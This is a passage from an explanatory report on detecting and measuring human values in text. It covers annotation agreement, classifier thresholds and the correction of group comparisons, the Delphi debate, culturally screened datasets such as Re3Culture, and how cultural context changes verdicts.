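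Researchers often treat an agreement score of 0.667 as the minimum for reliable labels. Only the Greek team passed it, with 0.680, and the German team had the lowest score, 0.340. Merging the 19 values into Schwartz's original ten raised overall agreement only to 0.546, so most of the disagreement wasn't about fine distinctions such as the one between personal and societal security. One text promised more qualified drivers to get children to school safely. One annotator labeled it universalism: concern and another labeled it security: societal, and both choices are easy to defend.

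These figures cover only passages that two annotators both marked, with at least half the words in common. They leave out cases where one annotator saw a value and the other didn't, so they don't show how well people agree on whether a sentence expresses a value. The curators' decisions made the final labels more consistent without making the sentences any less ambiguous.

### What the scores mean

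The contest organisers also supplied a machine translation of all the texts into English. The best systems that used it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.28. The two highest scores, 0.39 and 0.35, came from systems that used the original texts.

A program that gave every sentence all 19 labels would score about 0.06, so the systems had learned something. Macro-F1 is also demanding here because some values are very rare. Humility appears in 0.24% of the sentences, compared with 8.6% for societal security. Still, if a system detected a value with a precision and recall of 0.28, 72 of every 100 labels it assigned for that value would be wrong, and it would miss 72 of every 100 real mentions.

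One possible reason for the higher scores on the original texts is that translation loses wording that signals a value. Another is that the language of a text reveals which team labelled it. The teams assigned values at very different rates, to only 30% of the French and English sentences but 86% of the Hebrew ones. A system could therefore score higher by assigning values often in Hebrew and rarely in French, without recognising values any better. The overall scores don't show how much of the gap comes from this.

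### Context, larger models and value theory

Yeste and Rosso published several attempts to improve on these scores in 2026, all on the English version. Most of the gains were small.

Readers often need context beyond a sentence to identify the value it expresses. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives the example of a minister who argues that maintaining living standards requires immigration. A small fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, labelled the sentence as caring. With the full article and two short notes on values, it labelled the sentence as societal security, which matched the annotators' label. Across the test set, using the full document instead of the sentence alone raised macro-F1 by 0.025 for one DeBERTa model and by 0.038 for a larger one. Three prompted language models didn't benefit, and one of them lost 0.044. Fine-tuning on examples can teach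 a model which parts of an article matter, whereas a prompted model has to infer this from the instructions.

Larger models didn't always score higher. The best DeBERTa system scored 0.314, while the best of the prompted models, which had 12 to 123 billion parameters, scored 0.241. The comparison favours DeBERTa, which had trained on 44,758 sentences labelled by the same teams and could learn their implicit standard, such as which value they preferred in borderline cases. The prompted models had only a one-line definition of each value and no labelled examples. They are also older open models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

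For each input, the system retrieved the two notes closest in meaning from a collection of 58 definitions, guidelines and contrasts between similar values. Using these notes raised macro-F1 by 0.013 to 0.030. Yeste and Rosso then replaced them with random notes from the same collection. Gemma, one of the prompted models, lost most or all of its improvement, so that improvement had depended on the notes being relevant. DeBERTa, given full documents and retrained with random notes, scored 0.311, almost the same as the 0.314 it reached with relevant ones. Its improvement therefore isn't evidence that it applied the value's definition to the sentence.

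*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested adding the two preceding sentences, the topics of the text, and lists of moral and emotional words to its models. These additions had mostly small or inconsistent effects. Averaging the predictions of a few models was more dependable, though it raised macro-F1 only from 0.286 to 0.303 on one group of values.

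The same study shows how changing the test can raise a score without improving detection. A first model decided whether a sentence expressed any value, and a second model sorted the sentences that passed into broader groups of values. The score for one pair of groups rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when only the sentences that passed were counted, but on the complete test set it was 0.58 with or without the first model. The first model had removed many easy sentences that expressed no value from the calculation, and the second model could not recover the values that the first had missed.

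Schwartz's circle may also help classifiers, since neighbouring values should appear together more often than opposing ones. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes a program that revises a classifier's labels by giving a bonus to neighbouring values and a penalty to opposing ones. It changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences. The revised labels fitted the circle better, but macro-F1 rose only from 0.2934 to 0.2943. A random order of the values didn't produce the better fit, so the improvement depends on the order in Schwartz's theory. Labels that fit the circle better aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because a politician may well appeal to opposing values, such as freedom and security, in one sentence.

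### The threshold decides the count

Many researchers use value classifiers to count how often values appear in a body of text, and don't need the result for any particular sentence. In their study of measurement, Yeste and Rosso found that these counts depend heavily on the decision threshold. Their main system averages the probabilities from three DeBERTa models. The table shows its results with three ways of setting the threshold.

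| Threshold | Value mentions, compared with the annotators | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every value | 39% too few | 0.284 |
| One threshold that gives the best macro-F1 | 28% too many | 0.335 |
| A separate threshold for each value, matched to the annotators' rate | 1% too many | 0.336 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the system finds too few mentions of a rare value because its confidence rarely gets that high. Tuning the threshold for macro-F1 leads to the opposite error because F1 does not count sentences correctly left unlabelled. Suppose 100 sentences carry a value, and a system labels 60 sentences with it, 30 of them correctly. Its F1 is 2 × 30 / (60 + 100) = 0.375. A lower threshold adds 50 labels, and F1 rises to 2 × 40 / (110 + 100) = 0.381 even though only 10 of the new labels are correct. The number of labelled sentences goes from 40% below the true count to 10% above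 it.

If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, F1 is highest when the threshold is half the best F1 it can reach. For a best score of 0.335, that would be about 0.17, a threshold at which the system labels sentences that probably don't express the value. Yeste and Rosso's system used a somewhat higher threshold, between 0.23 and 0.29, because its raw probabilities in that range were too high.

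Matched thresholds avoid the problem. If annotators found a value in 5% of a sample, the developer sets the threshold so that the system also labels 5% of that sample. The system then misses as many mentions as it wrongly adds, so the two errors cancel out in the total. A sample of 50 annotated documents was typically enough to bring the total within 5%.

A system can count how often a value appears almost perfectly even if many of its individual labels are wrong. When it gives a label about as often as the annotators do, its precision, recall and F1 are nearly equal, so a macro-F1 of 0.336 means that only about a third of its labels are correct for the average value. That might be acceptable for measuring how often a party appeals to tradition, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether one sentence conflicts with tradition.

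### Why differences between groups shrink

Researchers usually want to compare groups of texts. According to a tutorial by GESIS, a German social science institute, ValuesML began with the idea of comparing the values that media in different countries associate with the same topic. A system can get the overall total right and still get such a comparison wrong.

Yeste and Rosso illustrate this with a value that appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. The classifier finds half of the sentences that carry the value (a detection rate of 0.50) and wrongly labels 5% of the sentences that don't (a false-alarm rate of 0.05).

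| | Manifestos | News |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 14% | 6% |
| Correct labels | 0.50 × 14% = 7% | 0.50 × 6% = 3% |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 86% = 4.3% | 0.05 × 94% = 4.7% |
| Share that the classifier reports | 11.3% | 7.7% |

The true difference is 8 percentage points, but the classifier measures only 3.6. It misses more mentions in the manifestos because they contain more, and it raises slightly more false alarms in the news. The average of the two measured shares is 9.5%, close to the true average of 10%, so checking the overall total would hardly reveal the problem.

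When the error rates are the same in both groups, the reported difference is

reported difference = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

Here that gives 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation.

If the error rates are known, the true shares can be recovered by subtracting the false-alarm rate from each reported share and dividing by 0.45. This gives (11.3 − 5) / 0.45 = 14% for manifestos and (7.7 − 5) / 0.45 = 6% for news. The method works only if the error rates are the same in both groups, and in the actual data they weren't. For universalism: concern, the classifier falsely labelled 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without the value but only 2.8% of such news sentences, and it found 55% of the real mentions in manifestos but 41% in news. As a result, the correction turned a true difference of 10.2 points into one of 30.4.

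When the thresholds matched the annotators' rates, the uncorrected differences between manifestos and news were about the right size on average, because the extra false alarms in manifestos happened to offset the shrinkage. Nothing offset it across the nine languages, where differences shrank by about 40%.

Annotated documents from each group repair much of this, because they reveal how far the classifier is off in that group. Yeste and Rosso add the error to the classifier's result:

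corrected share = classifier's share in all of the group's texts + (annotators' share − classifier's share in the annotated texts)

In the example, suppose annotators find the value in 14% of a sample of manifesto sentences and 6% of a news sample, while the classifier's figures are 11.3% and 7.7%. The corrections are then +2.7 points for manifestos and −1.7 points for news. The corrected shares are 14% and 6%, so the difference is again 8 points. In practice, the correction is never this exact, because real samples differ by chance from the texts they represent.

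Yeste and Rosso tested the method on 684 comparisons between pairs of languages. The annotators' labels showed a statistically significant difference in 126 of them. The corrected version adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies, then averages them to get the classifier's share.

| Method | Average error | Significant differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's counts with matched thresholds | 1.29 points | 49% |
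| Annotated documents alone | 1.34 points | 74% |
| Classifier corrected with each group's documents | 0.94 points | 86% |

Combining the classifier with annotated documents still works better than using the annotated documents alone. The result in the last row used about 58 annotated documents per language. With about 22, the corrected version found 60% of the significant differences, and with about six it did worse than plain counts. A researcher comparing 30 countries would need annotators for hundreds of documents.

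### Different cultures or different annotators?

Even a classifier that matched the annotators' labels perfectly would be a problem for cultural comparisons, because the annotation teams' habits differed widely. In the raw counts, Israeli texts appeal to values almost three times as often as French ones. Some of that gap may be real, some may come from the different procedure used to select the Hebrew articles, and the rest may come from annotators who saw values where another team would have seen none.

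The collection can't separate these causes because the teams labelled different texts. Correcting the classifier with each group's documents doesn't help, since this brings back the team's habits along with any real difference. Scharfbillig and colleagues list annotators' sensitivity, media coverage and conventions of public debate among the possible reasons for the variation. They compared similar passages across languages and had the team leaders discuss cases with different labels, which may have made the teams' interpretations more similar.

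One partial remedy is to compare each value's share of the mentions a team found, rather than the number of mentions. For example, if security accounts for 20% of all value mentions in one language and 10% in another, the gap can't be explained by one team finding more values overall. Yeste and Rosso reached the same conclusions about their methods when they compared languages this way. However, a team may also favour particular values. If one team tends to read a sentence about safe school transport as concern for others and another reads it as security, the shares will differ even if the newspapers express the same values equally often.

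Language is also a loose proxy for culture in this collection. Most of the English articles come from Ireland, while the English manifestos come from the United Kingdom and the United States. Comparing manifestos with news in the same language is safer, because the same team labelled both. Those comparisons gave nearly the same ranking of differences as the whole collection, so differences between the labelling teams probably don't explain the contrast between manifestos and news.

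Other measures of moral language also have problems across languages. *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025) reports that measures based on a different theory of values did not give consistent results on party manifestos in multiple languages. A difference between countries that appears with only one measure may therefore come from the measure.

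### Large models as judges of value expression

Prompting a language model to rate the values in a text avoids training a classifier, but the ratings need the same checks. Yeste and Rosso tried Gemma-2-9B, the best of four small models that could run on their hardware. When they prompted it with solved examples, it found 61% or 86% too many value mentions, depending on whether another model first filtered out sentences without values. After fine-tuning, it found 54% too few.

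Gemma-2-9B also reversed a difference between party manifestos and news. Annotators found stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. Gemma-2-9B's figures were 1.7% and 4.9%, so a researcher relying on them would have concluded that the news appeals to novelty more than the parties do. This was one small model from 2024 with one set of examples, and a stronger model may well do better. But general ability doesn't guarantee accurate counts, and researchers would need annotated texts from both groups to notice such a reversal.

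*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with people's ratings of how strongly an AI system's advice expressed a value, on a scale from 1 to 6. Fifty-one people each rated ten pieces of advice. For each piece, they rated three values that a separate classifier had labeled relevant and three that it had labeled irrelevant, which gave 3,060 pairs of human and model ratings. The correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation and 0 would mean none.

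A correlation of 0.48 means the model's ratings account for just under a quarter of the variation in people's ratings (0.48² = 0.23). Some of that agreement may reflect the easy contrast between relevant and irrelevant values, although people didn't find the contrast very sharp. On average, they rated the supposedly irrelevant values 3.2 out of 6, compared with between 4.4 and 4.6 for the values the system had chosen to emphasise for the user.

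A judge like this can still be useful for comparing two systems over hundreds of answers, because many errors average out. It is less suitable for deciding whether a single answer expresses a value. Correlation also doesn't show whether the two scales match. If the model scored every text one point higher than people did, the correlation would stay the same, but a rule such as "4 or above means the value is present" would give different results.

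Part of the gap between the model and human raters arises because the raters disagree with each other. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate 30 posts each from the social network X, and most posts had about six raters. For a post saying that not all disabilities are visible, every rater saw a strong expression of universalism: concern and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble when judging other people, while others saw hardly any humility in it.

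People agreed little with one another across the whole set, and a general GPT model agreed with them even less. In earlier studies cited in *Personalized Alignment*, by contrast, models matched a group's consensus better than individual annotators did. The studies used different texts and comparisons, so a good result in one setting doesn't validate a model for another.

Epstein and colleagues then fine-tuned a model and adjusted its predictions to each person, using a small number of that person's ratings. Its predictions correlated with the person's other ratings 66% more strongly than two people's ratings correlated with each other, and 28% more strongly than the majority view correlated with the person's ratings. The model had become better at predicting how a particular reader would see a post, which is different from applying a written definition of humility, because a definition would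 have to give the same answer for every reader.

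## Whose judgements count as the right answer?

A classifier's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the reference labels. If readers disagree about a text, as Epstein and colleagues' readers did about humility, the same verdict can match one person's label but not another's. A score therefore depends on who supplied the labels and what question they answered. Developers get labels from five main sources.

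| Source | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdicts from crowdworkers | Predicting what similar workers would say | One to three verdicts can't show how divided people are |
| Opinion surveys | Estimating how common a view is in a population | The questions are general and don't concern particular texts |
| Text that models write in the role of a culture's members | Producing many examples cheaply | It reflects the model's picture of the culture, including stereotypes |
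| Preference ratings | Finding out which of several answers people like best | People may like an answer for reasons unrelated to values |
| Judgements by screened community members | Estimating a community's verdicts on the texts it judged | High cost, and usually few people per text |

Whoever the labellers are, they need prescriptive guidelines if the classifier is supposed to apply a stated value.

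### From ETHICS to Delphi

Two early collections of crowdworkers' judgements, both described in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), differ in whether their standard is stated or implicit. ETHICS contains clear-cut scenarios labelled ethical or unethical under one of five schools of thought, so a developer can ask a model for, say, a utilitarian verdict. Social Chemistry 101 pairs everyday actions with rules of thumb and judgements from crowdworkers. Much of its material comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute.

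Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was trained on both collections. A user typed in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a short judgement, such as "it's bad". It had no separate input for a value or a cultural setting. Its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, had 1.7 million judgements. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry 101 and only 21,000 from ETHICS. The rest came from a collection of short moral stories and another on social bias in online posts.

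According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, the developers used the crowdworkers' judgements unchanged as the right answers, whatever standard the crowdworkers had in mind. They used only the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, so Delphi didn't learn from the labels for theories such as utilitarianism.

Delphi could take some context into account. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples kept out of training, it matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. But Delphi had been trained on judgements from the same collections, while GPT-4 had no solved examples in its prompt. Adding such examples raised the score of the older GPT-3 from 60.2% to 82.8%. Part of Delphi's lead therefore probably came from learning how these crowdworkers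 tended to answer.

Visitors to the website soon found flaws in Delphi's judgements. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors could also get it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes accepting its terms before asking a question.

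### The dispute over averaging

Talat and colleagues object to treating an average of moral verdicts as a system of ethics. People revise their moral views through argument and dissent from accepted norms. A model trained on the verdicts of one period can reproduce the typical opinion of its labellers, but it can't replace that process. If nine out of ten labellers accept a practice, the tenth labeller's objection counts as an error in training, even if it would have persuaded the other nine.

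Talat and colleagues also argue that diversity couldn't serve the purpose Delphi's developers wanted it for. A description of people's moral opinions should include conflicting views, but a model that gives one verdict on each new situation has to choose between them, and collecting more views doesn't determine which to choose. The developers called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, but Talat and colleagues reply that a moral verdict on a new situation is a recommendation about how people ought to act.

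The labels also had more ordinary problems. Where the source datasets recorded who the annotators were, most were white and lived in the United States. Talat and colleagues add that three crowdworkers assessed whether a generated judgement was plausible, and the majority decided the correct label. Some of Delphi's judgements were health advice or religious rules rather than moral judgements, for example that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee.

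Delphi's developers later defended their approach in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They base it on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which is to collect many people's judgements on many cases and look for the patterns behind them. They also favour learning from examples because machines have trouble applying abstract principles that conflict, such as "don't lie" and "don't hurt people you love", and because learning from a large crowd leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views.

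The 2025 account makes a narrower claim about whose morality Delphi learned, describing it as a system trained to predict the judgements of participants in the United States, most of them educated and white. It says that publishing those judgements doesn't mean endorsing them, and acknowledges that Delphi is biased and has little awareness of other cultures. Its list of training sources no longer includes Scruples, a collection of moral dilemmas that Talat and colleagues had found among the original sources.

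Jiang and colleagues address the mixture of moral and other judgements by citing psychologists who see no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions. This might justify including the rule about coffee, but it doesn't make advice about allergies a moral judgement. The 2025 examples still include "it's dangerous" as Delphi's verdict on throwing a metal ball.

Rawls also provides an answer to the objection about averaging. He later argued that ethics has to work from both ends, with people using general principles to correct their judgements about cases and using those judgements to revise the principles, a method called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi works only from cases, and they experimented with adding principles as constraints. This concedes much of the objection. Someone has to choose the principles, which brings back the moral discretion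 that learning from a crowd was supposed to reduce. In a classifier with a stated value, the user makes that choice, and the labels have to show what the value requires in particular cases.

### Re3Culture

People in the United States are the wrong reference population for a classifier meant for Seoul or Singapore. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for the Re3Culture dataset. They screened participants for a lasting connection to the community, considering together their nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and the culture they identified with. Participants also needed some familiarity with language models.

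The researchers sought a mix of ages and genders among those who qualified. They also sought people from different regions of China, different ethnic groups in Singapore, and both metropolitan and other areas in Japan and South Korea. They didn't aim to match each country's population exactly. Local companies recruited the participants because a common research platform had only dozens of annotators in China and Singapore. An hour of a participant's time cost between $15 in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including the companies' services.

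The paper's abstract reports more than 700 participants, but its detailed table lists 924, all of whom completed value questionnaires. The table's averages imply that only about 500 also answered questions about concrete situations. Those participants gave 6,402 sets of answers to 4,219 different questions.

The questions came from real conversations with chatbots and from existing datasets. Language models removed questions that didn't depend on values, seemed unrealistic, or produced similar answers when the models played members of different cultures. Participants then chose from the remaining questions, but could answer one only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for each of distinctiveness, realism and importance to their culture. The set therefore favours questions on which people expect cultures to differ, so differences between countries would probably be smaller in ordinary text.

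For each question, participants ranked the values that mattered, wrote a recommended answer and listed responses they would consider inappropriate. They did this twice, once for what their community expects and once for what they personally think. One Singaporean, considering whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight, ranked modesty first for the community but personally ranked rewarding competence first. A developer who wants to predict a community's verdict has to decide which set of answers to use. Neither set provides ready-made labels, since participants didn't judge whether a given text conforms to a given value.

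### How well the cheaper sources work

Researchers can use Re3Culture to check how far other sources can replace such judgements. Questionnaires are the obvious candidate, because researchers already have them for many countries. Yao and colleagues scored each participant on Schwartz's ten values with a standard 21-item questionnaire. For pairs of values that the participant had ranked one above the other in a concrete situation, they checked whether the questionnaire gave the same order. It did so about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order.

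This weak result may partly come from the method, because GPT-5.4 had to assign each value that participants chose to one of Schwartz's ten, and some, such as "being honest while staying tactful", don't fit any of them neatly. But people's priorities also changed with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20% of the total weight and self-direction 15%. On personal life choices, conformity received 12% and self-direction 36%. A national profile that ranks conformity above self-direction would therefore be a poor guide to how people judge a text about choosing a career.

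Turning survey results into labels can also hide disagreement. To train some of the models in their comparison, Yao and colleagues treated each country's most common survey answer as the correct one. They note that this reduces the differences of opinion within a country to a single label.

Using models to play the members of a culture is cheaper still. Yao and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models, five developed for particular regions, and 22 versions of another model that they had fine-tuned on data about one of the four cultures. In some tests, the model received the age, gender and background of a real participant and answered as that person. The simulated people differed less from one another than the real groups did. Among real participants, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale, compared with 0.354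 between cultures. A simulation that removes the differences within a country can therefore lose nearly as much variation as exists between countries.

Some of the uniformity may come from the simulation settings, because each simulated person answered only once and with little randomness. The simulations were usually closer to participants aged 18 to 44 than to older ones, and in Singapore they were closer to Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly all the cultures, they were closer to what people thought their community valued than to what people valued themselves, so labels from such simulations would probably reproduce a culture's public image.

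People rate chatbots' answers for mixed reasons. Yao and colleagues examined 775 conversations about values or controversial topics from PRISM, a collection in which people rated chatbots' answers and commented on their choices. People cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of the comments, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. If the ratings mainly reflected values, people should cite this agreement more often when the two answers express more different values. The share rose from 5.7% in the quarter of cases with the most similar values to 15.5% in the next quarter, but then fell to 13.9% and 10.4%. People may not mention every reason they have, so values could matter more than the comments suggest, but a developer still can't assume that the preferred answer is the one that conforms to the rater's values.

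Two people can also give the same answer because of different values. One question asked whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Two Singaporeans said it should remain a personal choice. One gave top rank to educating people with facts, followed by using resources wisely, while the other gave top rank to freedom of choice and voluntary participation. Similarly, a Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean's reason was accuracy and the Chinese participant's main reason was public safety and social order. Yao and colleagues offer these pairs as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

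For a value classifier, this means agreement on a label isn't evidence that people applied the stated value. If both Singaporeans approved a text opposing pressure from neighbours, a developer might record that it conforms to "respect people's freedom", although only one had ranked that value.

Asking people to name their values makes their reasons easier to see. A language model classified 95.3% of participants' answers as consistent with the values they had ranked, but the researchers had told participants to let those rankings guide their answers. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the model still classified 84.5% of the answers as consistent, so an answer often doesn't reveal which value the person ranked first.

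### People disagree most about their own country

Screening labellers for membership of a community doesn't make them agree. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the survey's 63 scenarios set a local custom against a personal preference. At a family meal in India, for example, a person could eat with the right hand, as custom expects, or with whichever hand is convenient. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

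Agreement, the share of people who chose the more common answer, was 80% to 81% when people judged scenarios set in their own country, 89% to 91% for countries close to theirs, and 88% to 89% for distant ones. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety within their own group and understand unfamiliar cultures through simpler ideas. Another possible explanation is that the survey's instructions identified one option as the local expectation, so someone who knew nothing about the country could choose it.

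Group size may also have affected the figures. Borah and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each scenario and demographic group, and small groups look more united than they are. In a group of three, at least two people must agree, so the score can't fall below 67%. If fewer people judged each foreign scenario, this would account for some of the gap.

Still, the result is a reason not to choose labellers by how well they agree, because people judging a foreign country could produce the most consistent labels while knowing the least about it. The ValueEval'24 annotators' low agreement score doesn't by itself show that they were unsuitable.

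The wording of the question also changes the labels. Brazilians chose the personal preference in 42% of answers about their own behaviour but in 30% of answers about what was appropriate. South Africans showed the opposite pattern, with 34% and 41%. A dataset that combines the two kinds of answer would make people appear to disagree partly because they were answering different questions.

Borah and colleagues then asked six language models both questions. Some models often chose the same option as most people but misjudged how large that majority was. Qwen, for instance, matched the majority well on questions about personal behaviour, but across both types of question, the share of its answers that followed custom differed from the human share by an average of 19 percentage points.

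The models were worse at recognising which scenarios divided people. The researchers had each model answer as people from different countries and demographic groups, then measured how much those simulated people agreed. The highest correlation between agreement among simulated people and agreement among real people was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. On questions about what was appropriate, the simulated people agreed 96% of the time. The human figures are uncertain because the groups were small, which limits how high the correlation could be. All six models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

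### When 55% say yes

Suppose the staff of a large company judge whether the sentence "She told her colleague in front of the team that his plan was full of errors" conforms to or conflicts with the value "avoid giving offence". Half the staff are engineers, and 80% of them say it conforms. The other half work in sales, and only 30% of them say it conforms. Overall, 55% of the staff say it conforms and 45% say it conflicts. A developer could record this result in three ways.

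| Reference label | Record for this sentence | What a user who needs a yes or no has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Conforms | Nothing, but the user doesn't learn that 45% disagree |
| Distribution | 55% conforms, 45% conflicts | Decide how much disagreement is acceptable |
| Subgroups | Engineers: conforms. Sales: conflicts | Decide whose verdict applies |

The majority label is the cheapest and easiest to use. A classifier that answers "conforms" gets full marks for the sentence, although it contradicts nearly half the staff. The label is also unreliable when few people vote. If the developer asks three randomly chosen employees, the chance that at least two say "conflicts" is

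3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³ = 0.43

With 101 employees, the chance of a majority for "conflicts" is still about 16%.

A distribution keeps the disagreement and changes what a model learns. A common training penalty is

L = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's probability for "conforms" and q is the target. With a majority label, q is 1, so the penalty keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, from 0.60 at p = 0.55 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. With the distribution of judgements as the target, q is 0.55, so the penalty is lowest at p = 0.55, where it is 0.69, and rises to 2.08 at p = 0.99. The model therefore learns to predict a probability that reflects the community's division instead of a confident "conforms".

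The user still has to turn 55% into a decision. A manager who flags remarks when more than half the staff see a conflict would let this one pass, but a manager whose threshold is one third would flag it. A written policy can set the threshold in advance. The office policy described earlier defined offence as what most people in the setting would take as an insult, so 45% is not enough. If the definition were "a substantial minority" instead, the verdict would probably change.

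Measuring how people's judgements are distributed takes many respondents. A random sample of 100 employees gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, too wide to tell 55% from an even split. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 380 people for a single sentence. Re3Culture has an average of 1.5 sets of answers per question, so it can describe a community's priorities across a topic but can't show how the community divides on a particular question.

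A distribution can also preserve mistakes. If some employees said "conflicts" because they thought the criticism was inaccurate, they were judging honesty instead of offence. Their answers should be counted if the classifier is meant to predict the staff's verdict, but if it is meant to apply the stated value, the developer should clarify the instructions and ask again.

If engineers and sales staff have separate labels, fewer people disagree with the label for their group. 20% of engineers and 30% of sales staff still disagree, which is 25% of all staff, compared with 45% under the majority label. If the criticised colleague works in sales, the manager has a reason to choose "conflicts". If the team includes both groups, the separate labels don't give the manager an answer.

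Someone also has to choose the groups. Dividing the staff by age might give 55% in every group, and the extra labels would then add nothing. Each group needs its own sample, and the classifier needs the relevant group as an input. As with reclaimed slurs, inferring a person's group from the text can lead to the wrong result.

Another option is to mark the sentence as contested and send it to a person, much as SEA-SafeguardBench, a safety test for Southeast Asia, has a "sensitive" label. This avoids false certainty, but the reviewer still needs a rule for deciding. Developers can at least keep each person's judgement and the relevant background information, as Yao and colleagues did, so that they can calculate any of the three kinds of label later. A company that stored only "conforms" would have to survey its staff again to learn that the sales department disagreed.

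## How does cultural context change the verdict?

In the office example, changing only K, the cultural context, changes the verdict on the remark about the colleague's plan. Context can determine what an act means, which norm applies to it, or how much a value weighs against other values.

### Meaning, norms and weights

Suppose a dinner guest eats everything on his plate, and the stated value is "show appreciation for your host's cooking". *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule from Egypt that guests should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. Under that rule, the empty plate conflicts with the value. Borah and colleagues describe the opposite custom for Ukraine, where guests should finish the meal and compliment the host, so the empty plate conforms to the value there.

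The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that many apparent disagreements about values are differences in what an act means. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* retells his example of lending money at interest. In biblical times, people mostly borrowed because they were in need, and charging them interest was the sin of usury. Under capitalism, people often borrow to fund profitable production, and the interest gives the lender a share of the profit. Only the first kind of loan breaches a value such as "do not exploit people in need".

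This doesn't explain every disagreement. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, reports the relativist reply that this explanation fails for many disputes, such as whether it is right to eat animals or to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. If the relativists are right, describing the setting more fully won't bring people closer to agreement on such cases.

Whether the sentence "He undressed in front of his host" conforms to the value "respect your host" depends on the setting. Borah and colleagues list a Finnish custom of entering a host's private sauna without a swimsuit or towel, so in the sauna the sentence conforms to the value. At the dinner table, an ordinary norm about dress applies, and the sentence conflicts with the value. Both scenes take place in Finland, so even a classifier with information about Finnish customs has to determine which norm applies.

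In *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model reads the situation and lists the norms that apply, then a second model uses the list to answer. On 483 questions about cultural situations, the second model mentioned a relevant norm in 52% of its answers when it worked alone and in 73% when given the first model's list. Training the first model to identify norms raised this to 77%. The first model was larger, so part of the gain may come from its knowledge. The second model reached only 58% when it did its own preliminary reasoning.

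People may also agree on what an act means and which norm it breaks but disagree about how much that matters. The earlier weighted sum gave avoiding offence a weight of 0.6 and honest criticism a weight of 0.4, and the verdict on the office remark was "conflicts". In a community that cares more about candour, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7. The total is then −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 and the remark conforms, although everyone still agrees that it was an insult.

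Societies differ in these weights. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Societies that prioritised liberty and care over purity were more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that people thought would have bad consequences in a particular situation.

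The relative weights of values matter if the user supplies several values. They also matter if the classifier has to predict a community's verdict, because the community may weigh values the user never mentioned. They make no difference if the user supplies a single value and only asks whether a text conforms to it.

In practice, how much weight people give a value is hard to separate from what they mean by it. Ragsdale asked people to explain the values they had ranked and found that the explanations tended to vary with the rank. A person who ranked equality first had something very different in mind from a person who ranked it last. So if one community ranks equality lower than another does, the two may also understand the word differently.

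### NormAd

Rao and colleagues built NormAd to test how well models judge an act when they have more or less context. They took etiquette customs for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that several Australian organisations produce from interviews with members of each community. GPT-4 turned the customs into about 2,600 short stories that don't name a country. In one example, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's home. The model has to answer whether this was socially acceptable, with the options "yes", "no" and "neither". It receives one of three kinds of context:

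- a country, such as "India"
- the country and an abstract value, such as respect for traditional cleanliness and hygiene
- a rule of thumb, such as "avoid eating food with your left hand"

The models in the original study are old, but *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a corrected version of the stories. The table shows the accuracy of people, GPT-4 in the original study, and two of the newer models.

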